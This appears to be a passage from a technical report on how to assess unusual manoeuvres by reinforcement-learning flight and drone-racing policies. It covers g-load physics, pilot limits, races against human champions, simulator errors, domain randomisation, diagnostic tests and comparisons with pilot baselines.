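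*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) offers an explanation for jittery commands in vehicles. A vehicle's inertia averages out rapid changes of command, so a smooth command and a jittery one with the same average produce nearly the same motion and earn nearly the same reward. Training therefore does nothing to remove the jitter. In a driving simulator, Shamass trained a second network to imitate a smoothed version of the first network's commands. The second network's steering was 14 to 21 times less jittery, with no significant difference in how often the car crashed or reached its destination. The jitter evidently contributed little to the task, although this is one researcher's work in two driving simulators.

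In other cases, rapid commands do seem to help. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) says reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals for reward. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid robot followed its target motions better without smoothness penalties in its reward, but rapid oscillation made up 6.3% of the variation in its commands, compared with 0.9% for a baseline with the penalties.

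The oscillation can damage hardware whether or not it earns reward. On a real drone, Mysore and colleagues' smoother policy used almost 80% less power than an earlier learned controller, whose commands could overheat the motors. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) still calls such oscillation a significant obstacle to real-world use of these policies.

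A simple check is to count how many times the roll command switches direction during a roll. The fastest roll from one angle to another needs only one switch, so if the flight log shows ten, the need to roll quickly does not explain the other nine.

### Why a policy might push to turn left

Saving time may also explain the X-62A's left turn, in which the agent banked right and pushed. Let φ be the bank angle, positive to the right, and n the load factor. In multiples of the aircraft's weight, the lift has two parts:

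$$\text{right: } n\sin\varphi, \qquad \text{up: } n\cos\varphi$$

Rolling a further 180 degrees reverses both parts. Replacing a pull with an equal push also reverses both, so doing the two together leaves the lift unchanged. A policy can therefore produce the same lift in two ways, and they may need very different amounts of roll. For a turn to the left and downwards, starting with the wings level:

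| | Roll left and pull | Roll right and push |
|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | 135° left | 45° right |
| Load factor | +3 g | −3 g |
| Lift to the left | 2.12 × weight | 2.12 × weight |
| Lift downwards | 2.12 × weight | 2.12 × weight |
| Time to roll at 180° a second | 0.75 s | 0.25 s |

The push needs only a third as much roll, which saves half a second. Once the roll is over, lift and gravity together accelerate the aircraft at about 3.8 g, so three seconds after the manoeuvre begins, the half-second head start has put it about 46 metres further from its original path. The roll rate is only illustrative, but the time saved doesn't depend much on the rate being steady. If the aircraft speeds up and slows down its roll at 360 degrees per second squared, as in the earlier example, the longer roll takes 1.22 seconds and the shorter one 0.71 seconds.

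Pushing needs less roll than pulling only when the aircraft has to accelerate downwards as well as sideways. In a level turn the lift must point partly upwards, so a pilot who pulls banks less than 90 degrees, which is less roll than pushing would need. Wang's left turn became a bunt and then a dive, which fits this condition.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The load factor has to change by 4 g for the push, from +1 to −3, but by only 2 g for the pull. If it changes at 8 g a second while the aircraft rolls, the push saves only a quarter of a second. The agent could also have pulled much harder than 3 g. Ignoring the time it takes to build up the load, an aircraft that rolls left and pulls 9 g overtakes the one that pushes after about 1.6 seconds. The push therefore makes most sense if the missile was very close, or if the agent had some reason not to pull hard, such as keeping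 its speed.

This is only a possible explanation, because the agent's reward does not appear to be public and Wang's account in Aerospace America gives no bank angle or load factor. The crew told the magazine that in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have evaded the missile. If the reward depended only on whether the missile hit, every manoeuvre in such a scenario would receive the same reward, and the agent's choice to push could have been arbitrary.

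### What pilots have to allow for and policies do not

In the lift equation, +3 g and −3 g differ only in sign, but they feel very different to a pilot. Positive g drains blood from the head. According to *Effects of training flights of combat jet pilots*, trained people without protection tolerate about 5.4 g when the load builds up at 1 g a second, and about 4.5 g at 2 g a second. A Eurofighter can build up load at 15 g a second, so its pilots may lose consciousness without first experiencing the greying of vision that warned earlier generations. *Pulmonary Function Changes in Fighter Pilots with Positive Pressure Ventilation* reports that between 7.7% and 24% of pilots in various surveys have passed out in flight from g.

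Pilots raise their g tolerance with pressure suits, pressurised breathing air and a straining technique in which they tense their muscles and take short, forced breaths. *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers* reports that the next generation of fighters will still be limited to about 9 g because of the pilot, although the aircraft could take more. The flight-control software may already enforce such a limit, which would then also apply to the policy. Below the limit, the policy can still apply g as quickly and as often as the reward makes worthwhile. Crew who aren't flying can't brace in advance, because they don't know when the pull is coming.

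Negative g sends blood towards the head, and the resulting pressure can cause bleeding in the brain or eyes. *Use of Attitude and Heading Reference System (AHRS)* gives this as the reason the body tolerates negative g much less well than positive g. Demir and colleagues ended any training run of their recovery system that went below −2 g, so the −3 g push in the table would have ended a run.

Kirkham, Wicks and Lowrey (1982) examined quick changes between negative and positive g in a report on pilots who lost consciousness during aerobatics. Negative g can slow the heart, according to *Selected Exogenous (Occupational and Environmental) Risk Factors for Cardiovascular Diseases*. If a pilot pulls hard straight after a push, the pulse is probably still slow when the brain needs more blood pressure. An assessor who checks only the highest and lowest g in a flight would miss this sequence, so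 it deserves separate attention.

Pilots can also become disoriented, because the balance organs in the inner ear can't distinguish a tilt from an acceleration and stop registering rotation during a long, steady turn. They learn to trust their instruments, but they still have reason to avoid manoeuvres that leave them unsure which way is up. A policy gets the aircraft's attitude from sensors, so it works equally well inverted if the sensors work upside down too.

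Pilots also need to see, and the view from a fighter is good above the canopy but poor below the aircraft. A pilot who rolls towards a threat and pulls keeps it in view, while one who pushes hides it under the floor. A policy that receives the threat's position as numbers does not need to keep it in view.

Humans also react more slowly. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports an average delay between seeing and acting of 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots and 40 milliseconds for its autonomous drone. In the earlier head-on example, where the aircraft close at 1,600 feet per second, they would travel about 350 feet closer together in 220 milliseconds and 64 feet in 40. Fighter pilots may differ from drone pilots, but a delay of about 220 milliseconds would use up much of the 500-foot gap that training rules require.

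The techniques instructors teach already allow for many of these limits. A pilot who rolls and pulls keeps the load positive and the threat in view without having to think about either. Before marking a policy down for not using a technique, it therefore helps to ask what the technique is for. An uncrewed aircraft may not need one that mainly protects the pilot's body, but the X-62A does, because it carries two people.

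Finally, pilots fear collisions, whereas Song and colleagues' racing policy lost 10 points for a crash during training, the same number it earned for finishing.

### Races between learned policies and champion drone pilots

Drone racing is the clearest public comparison between learned policies and expert pilots, because both fly similar aircraft round the same course. The pilots stand on the ground and watch video from the drone through a headset. They don't feel the drone's acceleration, so any difference between their flying and the policy's must come from something else, such as sight, reaction time, habit or attitude to risk.

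Autonomous drones used to be much slower than human pilots. In 2019, the winning drone in a contest sponsored by Lockheed Martin took 11 seconds to fly a course that the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew in 6 (Fortune, 2019). By 2022, Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, Swift, which used only its own camera and motion sensors, was racing human champions. It won 15 of 25 races against three of them and set the fastest time by half a second.

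Swift took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the pilots on average and flew tighter turns. In the split-S, a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of the course, whereas pilots plan no more than about one gate ahead. Over the whole race, Swift flew the shortest path, had the highest average speed and stayed closer to the limits of its motors. This is broadly what minimum-time control theory predicts.

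The pilots also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Swift's reward included a term for keeping that gate in view, but Swift had learned to fly some manoeuvres using other cues. *SkyDreamer* (2025) criticises this kind of reward for introducing human bias. A designer can use such a reward to make a policy keep the gate in view, as a pilot needs to, but the policy may then fly more slowly.

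Song and colleagues raced a different policy against the same three champions in June 2022. The policy recorded the best lap times, and its times varied less than the pilots'. It took a shorter path and passed closer to the edges of the gates. But it had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system in the arena, which Song and colleagues say partly explains its tight line. A human pilot with only a video feed has good reason to leave more room at the gates.

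An AI-flown drone first beat human champions in an international competition in April 2025, in Abu Dhabi, according to ESA (2025). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which flew with a single camera and reached 28 metres per second. Its policy commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second, and could take them from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. The drone knocked out three world-champion pilots, and its best time was 16.56 seconds. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots, or for the drone in the final, so they don't show how much faster it was. The best time they list for a pilot in any heat is 19.14 seconds.

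Hard turns and vibration also pushed this drone's accelerometers past their 16 g maximum, and the false readings caused several crashes until the team added a correction. A reward for speed would not have discouraged such turns unless the simulator had included the sensor failure. An assessor should look for the aircraft's own physical limits as well as those of a human pilot.

Human pilots have since won again. In *On Your Own* (2025), a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute recorded 5.60 seconds against a human pilot's 5.04. The institute's racing team lost the Abu Dhabi final to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim in January 2026, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026), published on the institute's own website. Kim and the team had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth, according to DroneDJ. The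 team had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*.

Crashes have decided many of these races. Swift lost ten, eight because it hit a gate or the other drone and two because it was slower. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly in races against Marvin Schaepper, one of the champions from 2022. Its policy learned in simulated races against many different opponents and used motion capture. In the table, completion is the average share of the three laps that a drone flew before crashing or finishing.

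| Race | Policy's completion | Schaepper's completion | Policy's best time | Schaepper's best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 100% | 100% | 16.07 s | 17.11 s |
| One policy against Schaepper | 100% | 53% | 16.28 s | 17.09 s |
| Three policies against Schaepper | 92% | 58% | 16.64 s | 25.78 s |

Schaepper never crashed when he flew alone. In the races he was usually behind, and Geles and colleagues report that he took more and more risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. Only nine races included him, so the percentages are rough. Kaufmann and colleagues noticed that pilots can also slow down when they have a clear lead. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind.

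Policies that train alone also perform badly when they race others. In Geles and colleagues' simulations, four copies of such a policy all chose the same line and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. The policy that had trained against varied opponents completed about 90% of the course when it raced three copies of itself. In races against a mixed field, it averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, compared with 4.93 for the policies trained alone, so learning to avoid collisions slowed it very little.

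## Telling a useful manoeuvre from a training or simulator error

The reward and the physics can suggest why an unfamiliar manoeuvre might work, as they did for the X-62A's left turn, but they can't show that it does. The manoeuvre may bring a gain that would carry over to a real aircraft. It may be an error that brings no gain, or brings one only in the simulator. It may also make no difference, in which case the policy could just as easily have learned something else. Telling these cases apart takes experiments, and it helps to know the common errors first.

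### Where errors come from

A policy is least reliable in states that were rare in its training. The interceptor drone in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* trained mainly on targets flying away from it. In simulation, it caught 83% of targets when it started behind them, but only 47% when it approached at 45 degrees. Against targets flying at 20 metres per second, partly outside its training range, it succeeded 70% of the time, while a simple rule that keeps the nose pointed at the target succeeded 92% of the time.

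Inputs can also leave their training range in ways that are easy to miss. An early version of the interceptor's policy received the time since the engagement began as an input. In real flight, the software ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the elapsed time far exceeded any value from training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The team then removed that input. A quick first check on any odd manoeuvre is to compare the inputs logged just before it with their training ranges.

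Simulator flaws are harder to find, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator. The interceptor's simulator had a bug that made turning about twice as hard as in reality, and the team discovered it only after the flight tests. The policy had still intercepted real targets, and it did only slightly worse in the corrected simulator, so a flaw doesn't always ruin a policy. A policy can also exploit what the simulator leaves out. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that jerky flying may be optimal for an idealised drone but strains a real drone's rotors and weakens control.

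Simulators also often leave out sensor noise and delay. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) notes that agents on the X-62A received their opponent's state directly, not through sensors. A manoeuvre that needs very precise aim might fail when the agent has to rely on radar. In the interceptor drone's early flights, data reached the policy 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training, and matching the two rates was one of the keys to getting it to fly properly. The team had simulated missed detections but no false ones, and in its first engagement with a real target, the drone flew a normal pursuit of what was probably a bird or another aircraft.

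Finally, a policy may learn habits that work only against the opponents it trained with. An early version of Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent won 38 more fights than it lost in 100 against one opponent, but only one more against another. Pope and colleagues eventually trained the agent against 30 different opponents as well as through self-play, and favoured the opponents that beat it more often. An odd-looking manoeuvre is worth testing against an opponent that the policy did not face in training.

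### When two computers produce different fights

Lockheed Martin's team found another source of error when it ran its agent on a different type of graphics processor. With the same network, inputs and software, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. Pope and colleagues suspect that the processors round numbers differently, but they did not confirm it. The agent acted 50 times a second, and each tiny difference changed the state from which it chose its next action. If such a difference doubled every second, it would grow about a million times in 20 seconds. Some fights diverged enough to turn a win into a loss.

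To remedy this, the team cut off the digits on which the processors disagreed. It trained all its policies with state values truncated to six decimal places and commands truncated to two. Commands of 0.374218 and 0.374219 both become 0.37, so the aircraft does the same thing on either machine. Truncation didn't obviously weaken the agent. The version the team entered in the contest used it and had the best record of the 13 versions in the team's evaluation.

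Truncation makes disagreements rarer but cannot rule them out, because 0.3699995 and 0.3700005 become 0.36 and 0.37. If commands fall evenly across their range, two that differ by a millionth will truncate to different values about once in 10,000 commands. With four controls and 50 decisions a second, that is roughly once every 50 seconds. Each time, truncation increases the difference from a millionth to a hundredth. Pope and colleagues don't report how often the processors still disagreed.

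A single fight is therefore weak evidence about a manoeuvre. The assessor should rerun the fight on the same machine and on another. If the outcome changes, only the average over hundreds of runs is useful evidence. *BVR Sim* needs the same care because its Python and C++ versions can produce different trajectories from the same scenario.

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in its simulator and in the real aircraft. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) measures it at each moment t as

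$$\text{gap}_t = \lVert \phi_t^{\text{real}} - \phi_t^{\text{sim}} \rVert_1$$

where φ is the aircraft's state, such as its rates of rotation, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. There are two ways to produce the simulated state. Engineers can feed the motor commands logged in a real flight into the simulator, which tests its physics alone. Or they can give the policy the same instructions in simulation and in flight and let it react to each. The result then includes the policy's reactions, which may correct errors in the physics or make them worse.

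The gap between simulation and real flight can look small or large depending on the measure. In *ASTER* (2026), a drone carrying a hanging load reached top speeds within 6% of those in simulation, but took 37% longer to fly a single loop (1.34 seconds, compared with 0.98 in simulation). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), drones settled on their targets as accurately in reality as in simulation, but a time-weighted measure of their tracking error was 35 to 60% higher. Short, violent manoeuvres give the aircraft no time to settle, so the simulator may well be least accurate where unfamiliar manoeuvres are most likely.

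### How domain randomisation works

Engineers rarely know every property of the real aircraft exactly. In domain randomisation, they train the policy on simulated aircraft with a range of properties, hoping that the real aircraft falls within that range.

1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it against measurements of the real aircraft.
2. They choose the quantities they are unsure about and set a range for each. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the drag and a control delay of 4 to 36 milliseconds. The interceptor's designers varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30% either way, starting with a much narrower range and widening it as training went on.
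3. Training consists of many simulated flights, and at the start of each one the simulator draws a new value from every range. The policy does not receive these values.
4. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the draws:

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{M}\right]$$

Here M is one version of the simulated aircraft, ν is the distribution the simulator draws M from, and V is the expected return of policy π on M.

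5. Engineers put the policy into the real aircraft without further training.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) derives a guarantee for this procedure. It defines the gap slightly differently, as the return the policy loses compared with the best possible policy for the real system. Under the paper's conditions, the loss over H decisions grows no faster than roughly √H, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the flight gets longer.

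The conditions are demanding. The real system must be one of the versions in the randomised set, and training must find the policy with the best average performance across that set. The policy also needs a memory of the flight so far to identify which version it is flying. Finally, the system must be able to get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Aircraft don't meet this last condition, because no command can return a crashed aircraft to flight. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst rate possible for any policy.

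Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average return, so a policy could do well on average and still exceed a limit, such as its maximum load factor, in a few draws. Randomisation also doesn't help with an effect that nobody thought to vary, such as the interceptor's false detections. A successful flight doesn't prove that the ranges were right, since the interceptor flew despite an error that made turning twice as hard, which is far outside a 30% range.

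*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) removed random pushes, variations in response and variations in control delay from training, one at a time. Policies that flew without direct measurements of position or speed were especially sensitive to which of these training included.

Randomising drag and delay during training can make a policy leave more margin than a pilot who knows the aircraft well, because its manoeuvres have to work across the whole range of values. The interceptor's designers describe their policy as deliberately conservative and say that randomising over such wide ranges reduces performance. An oddly cautious manoeuvre may therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty that was present in training but not in the real aircraft.

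### An F-16 policy in four other aircraft

In a related simulation-only experiment in 2026, the developers of BVR Sim trained a policy for long-range air combat on the F-16 alone, then had it fly four other aircraft without retraining. The policy commands only weapon firing and changes in heading, height and speed. A conventional inner controller turns the flight commands into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. The developers tested each aircraft with an inner controller tuned for it and again with the F-16's, in 960 fights each time against a fixed rule-based opponent.

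| Aircraft | Wins with its own inner controller | Wins with the F-16's inner controller |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Average of the four new aircraft | 45.5% | 13.2% |

The policy was the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the layer below it, the inner controller. An assessor who had seen only the F-22 with the wrong controller would have concluded that the policy was useless in that aircraft, but with the right controller it won four fights in five. So when a policy flies strangely in a new aircraft, it makes sense to check the inner controller first.

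The developers also trained a policy on all five aircraft, which raised the average across the five from 47.0% to 55.3%. But with the F-16's controller, this policy still won only 0.3% of its fights in the F-22, so training on varied aircraft did not make up for a mismatched controller. The comparison is limited because the developers could recover only overall totals from old runs and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. It is also not direct evidence about real aircraft.

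### Five tests for an odd manoeuvre

The assessor needs a log of the manoeuvre, including the full state just before it began, and a simulator that can start from that state.

| Test | Result that points to a real advantage | Result that points to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from the same state with small changes | The policy flies much the same manoeuvre and keeps its gain | The manoeuvre or its gain appears only from a few exact states |
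| Replace the manoeuvre with a pilot's | The return falls | The return rises, or stays the same |
| Retrain from other random seeds | Most of the new policies learn something similar | Only one policy learns it, and the others score just as well |
| Rerun in a second simulator | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Remove one input or reward term | The manoeuvre depends on something relevant, such as the missile's position | It depends on something irrelevant, such as a clock, or on a reward term with another purpose |

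The assessor might vary speed, height and the threat's direction by a per cent or two to see whether the manoeuvre changes. A sharp switch between manoeuvres can be reasonable. If a missile comes from directly behind, for example, turning left and turning right may be equally good, so a tiny change can reverse the turn. A manoeuvre that exploits a simulator flaw can also pass this test easily, because the flaw is usually still there under the slightly changed conditions.

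One test replaces the policy's odd manoeuvre with a pilot's. The simulator flies the pilot's commands for the same length of time, then hands control back to the policy. This can be unfair to the pilot, whose manoeuvre may leave the aircraft in a state the policy rarely met in training. If the policy then flies badly, the result counts against the pilot's manoeuvre. It is fairer to also repeat the test with a pilot or a conventional controller finishing the run. A higher return for the policy shows only that its manoeuvre works in this simulator and under this reward.

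**Other seeds.** A random seed sets the network's starting values and the random events of training. Policies retrained with different seeds still share the reward and the simulator, so they can all learn the same mistake. For example, more than 120 policies for the interceptor went straight to full throttle. This was probably sensible, because the hand-written controllers did the same, but agreement among the policies would not have been enough to show that. A useful manoeuvre can also appear in only one training run because it is hard to discover. Retraining can also be slow, as some of Lockheed Martin's flying policies took up to a month to train.

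**A second simulator.** Repeating the manoeuvre in a second simulator can expose an error in the first only if the two differ in the part suspected of error. BVR Sim and the AlphaDogfight simulation both use JSBSim for their flight dynamics, so a flaw there could affect both. If two simulators disagree, either could be wrong. The policy may also fail in the second one because its data rate or inner controller is different. Such a failure is weak evidence against the manoeuvre.

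**Inputs and reward terms.** Holding an input fixed can create combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, so any strange flying may be caused by the test itself. Retraining without the input avoids this but produces a different policy. In Search's simulated F-16, agents did better when they received only distances to nearby walls than when they also received the aircraft's own state. This doesn't show that speed and attitude are unimportant in flying, and neither version completed the course reliably. Changing the reward can also replace one problem with another. Earlier interceptor policies, which had a weaker penalty for flying at high angles to the airflow, swung the elevator up and down, while the later policy swung the rudder instead.

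### The interceptor's rudder

The rudder problem shows how such tests can narrow down the explanations for a manoeuvre. The aircraft yawed heavily from side to side in both simulation and real flight, even with its wings level. The team first wondered whether the yawing helped the policy judge distance, but it continued when an ideal camera cut the position error almost to zero. The yawing also did not seem to help the policy find lost targets again. The aircraft flew at about the same speed without it, so the policy was not using it as a brake.

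The designers then fed the policy false distances, and the swings grew with the supplied distance, whatever the real distance was. When they replaced the policy's rudder commands with a conventional damper, the interception rate did not fall significantly. The bug that made turning too difficult seemed an unlikely cause, because removing the rudder did less harm in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one.

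This evidence suggests that the swinging did little or nothing to help interception. The designers suspected that it earned some other reward, but could not confirm this. They compared interception rates, but comparing returns would have tested the idea directly. The reward also penalised fast rotation and abrupt commands, which makes the swinging harder to explain.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the earlier evasion agent, which earns +1 for a miss and −1 for a hit, turns by banking and pushing, as the X-62A did. The assessor restarts the simulator from just before the push and runs 1,000 engagements with the push and 1,000 with a pilot's roll and pull.

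| Simulator | Policy's push: misses (return) | Pilot's pull: misses (return) |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 82% (0.64) | 74% (0.48) |
| Second simulator | 71% (0.42) | 73% (0.46) |
| Training simulator with a limit on how fast g can change | 72% (0.44) | 73% (0.46) |

In the training simulator, the push is 8 percentage points better. The standard error of this difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

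$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18 + 0.74 \times 0.26}{1000}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points, so chance is a poor explanation. With small changes to the starting state, the policy still pushes in 960 of 1,000 runs. Four of five retrained policies also push. So far the push looks like a real advantage.

The advantage disappears in the second simulator. The assessor compares the two and finds that the training simulator lets the load factor change instantly, while the second limits the change to 8 g a second. The push needs the larger change in g, so leaving out this limit favours it. Adding the limit to the training simulator removes the advantage there too. The retrained policies agreed because they had all trained with the same flaw.

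The simulator error explains why the push looked better than the pilot's manoeuvre. The push still evades the missile about as well, and the 1- and 2-point differences could be due to chance, so the assessor would have to choose between the two on other grounds.

### What explanation methods add

Explanation methods try to show why a network chose an action. Saliency methods score each input by how much it affected the output. Surrogate methods train a simpler model whose rules people can read, such as a decision tree, to copy the policy.

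Nobody knows the true reasons for a large network's actions, so there is nothing to check the explanation against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe a 2020 study in which Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations that people had drawn from saliency maps of agents playing Atari games. Atrey and colleagues altered the games, for instance by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout, and many of the explanations failed. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console in software as a test case whose workings are fully known, but so far they have shown only that saliency-style methods can run on it.

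Other recent work also gives reasons for caution about explanations of a model's decisions. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied learned policies that plan vehicle routes. Altering the highest-scoring location changed the policy's decision about half the time, so the scores carried information. But three scoring methods that did almost equally well on this kind of test highlighted different types of input. For one network design, part of the pattern came from the network's structure, not from what it had learned. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, so a claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless the test is specified.

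A surrogate can also score well overall while failing to reproduce the manoeuvre being assessed. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) scores a surrogate by the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original policy. In a one-minute flight with ten decisions a second, a surrogate could get all ten decisions in a one-second manoeuvre wrong and still score 98.3%. An assessor should therefore ask for the score during the manoeuvre.

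Explanations are most useful for choosing what to test. If a saliency map gives the missile's distance a high score, the assessor can feed the policy a false distance, as the interceptor's designers did, and see whether the manoeuvre changes.

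## Measuring how far a policy's flying departs from pilots' flying

Pilots who complain that a policy "does not fly like us" are comparing it with flying they have done or seen. An assessor can make the same comparison numerically across thousands of simulated runs, too many for anyone to watch. This requires a set of flights by qualified pilots (the pilot baseline), a measure of how different two flights are, and a threshold above which a difference counts as unusual.

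Studies of air-combat agents often don't compare them with human pilots. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, trained a simulated wingman to fly in formation. They judged it by watching it fly and counting the runs in which it got within 250 metres of its assigned position, which it did in 7,597 of 9,000. No pilot flew the same task, so the results don't show whether a pilot would have flown it differently. Researchers can rarely borrow a baseline from earlier work either, because few studies use the same simulator. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, reviewed 24 groups of studies and found that no simulator was used by more than three of them.

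### How many pilots, and which ones

Pilots also fly differently from one another, so how unusual a policy's flying is depends on how much pilots vary. If a policy ends up 300 metres from either of two pilots evading the same missile, that is unusual if the pilots typically end up 20 metres apart, but not if they typically end up 400 metres apart.

A single recorded flight can't show how much flying varies between pilots. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fly loops and barrel rolls using one test pilot's trajectory for each manoeuvre, because such recordings are expensive. One trajectory was enough to teach an agent a loop, but if the agent strays five degrees from it, we can't tell whether a second pilot would have strayed further.

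Asking one pilot to fly more often is a poor substitute for finding more pilots. If J pilots fly m times each, the variance of their average on any measure is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Jm}$$

where σ_b is the spread between pilots and σ_w is the spread between one pilot's flights. Extra flights per pilot reduce only the second term.

The threshold also sets a minimum size for the group. If n pilots fly once each, the chance that another pilot's flight will be more extreme than all of theirs is 1/(n + 1). A 5% threshold therefore needs at least 19 pilots. It takes 59 pilots to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of pilots would fly beyond the most extreme flight in the baseline.

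The baseline also depends on the pilots' experience. In *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025), 46 novices and experts flew the same simulated task. The experts averaged 177 metres from the middle of the reference lines, with a standard deviation of 206 metres, while the novices averaged 874 metres, with a standard deviation of 818. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean would be about 590 metres for the experts and 2,500 for the novices, so a baseline that included novices could make almost any policy look normal. The baseline pilots should be qualified on the aircraft and current in the task.

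### Making the comparison fair

The pilots and the policy should start from the same speed, height, attitude, fuel state and threat position. Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023), in *Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace*, show how to match conditions in a simulator. Each of their 26 pilots landed three times alongside a second aircraft controlled by a human, an automated planner or a simpler algorithm. The pilots practised first, then flew the three landings in random order with the same starting positions each time.

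Even with matched starts, several other differences can make a comparison unfair:

- **Information.** Agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials knew their opponent's exact position, which a pilot never does. Flying the policy again after adding realistic noise and delay to its inputs would show how much of the difference comes from better information.
- **Limits and goals.** If the pilots must stay 500 feet from their opponent and the policy need not, the measurements will mostly reflect that rule. The pilots should also know how the run is scored. A pilot who saves speed for the rest of the mission will fly differently from a policy whose reward ends when the missile misses.
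- **Point of measurement.** It makes little sense to compare a network's raw output with the movement of the control surfaces under a pilot, because the flight-control software sits in between. Both sets of data should come from the same point in the chain.
- **The simulator.** Pilots in a fixed simulator feel no g and may push more readily than they would in the air, which would make a policy's negative g look more normal than it is. Strand and colleagues' fast simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure, so pilots' flights in it would say little about how they fly real aircraft.

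### Measures from the flight log

The simplest measures can be computed from a single flight's log, which contains N samples taken Δt seconds apart. In the table, u is the position of control i at sample k on a scale from −1 to 1, n is the load factor, h is the height, p is the aircraft's position, and q is the position of the nearest other aircraft.

| Measure | Formula | What it detects | What it misses |
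|---|---|---|---|
| Control activity | $\frac{1}{N\Delta t}\sum_{i,k}\lvert u_{i,k}-u_{i,k-1}\rvert$ | Busy controls | Whether there was one large movement or many small ones |
| Jerkiness | $\frac{1}{16N}\sum_{i,k}(u_{i,k}-u_{i,k-1})^2$ | Rapid jitter | Slow swinging |
| Time at limits | Share of samples with a control or the load factor within 5% of its limit | Bang-bang control | Whether the manoeuvre needed full control |
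| Negative-g time | Δt × number of samples with n < 0 | Pushing | How hard the push was, and whether a hard pull followed |
| Closest approach | $\min_k \lVert p_k-q_k\rVert$ | Near misses | How long the aircraft stayed close |
| Height margin | $\min_k\,(h_k-h_{\text{floor}})$ | Low flying | How fast the aircraft was descending |

The jerkiness formula averages a penalty used in the reward in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. The 16 scales the result to a maximum of 1 for four controls that can each move by 2 between samples. In a log with 50 samples a second, a rudder that swings fully from side to side once a second scores only about 0.0005. Such a low score may partly explain why the penalty did not stop the interceptor's rudder from swinging, although that depends on how fast the rudder swung and how heavily the designers weighted the penalty.

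Jerkiness also depends on the sampling rate. For the same steady movement of a control, the average squared change between samples is 25 times larger at 10 samples a second than at 50. The pilots' log and the policy's log therefore need to use the same rate.

The closest approach between two aircraft doesn't distinguish a brief crossing from a long stretch of close flying, so duration needs to be measured too. Navarro and colleagues recorded how long two aircraft spent within half a kilometre of each other.

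Negative g is not a reliable sign of a learned policy. Demir and colleagues had experts compare their final upset-recovery system with a conventional controller, and the conventional controller, not the learned system, exposed the pilot to negative g. The experts also preferred the timing of the learned system's recoveries.

### Comparing whole flights

Other measures compare two flights from beginning to end. The most obvious one, subtracting one flight from the other second by second, exaggerates differences in timing. Suppose a pilot's bank angle at one-second intervals is 0, 0, 60 and 60 degrees, and the policy's is 0, 60, 60 and 60. The policy has flown the same turn a second earlier, but subtraction gives a difference of 60 degrees at the second sample.

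Dynamic time warping removes such differences by stretching parts of each flight until they match as well as possible. If c(i, j) is the difference between sample i of one flight and sample j of the other, the smallest total difference up to that pair is

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

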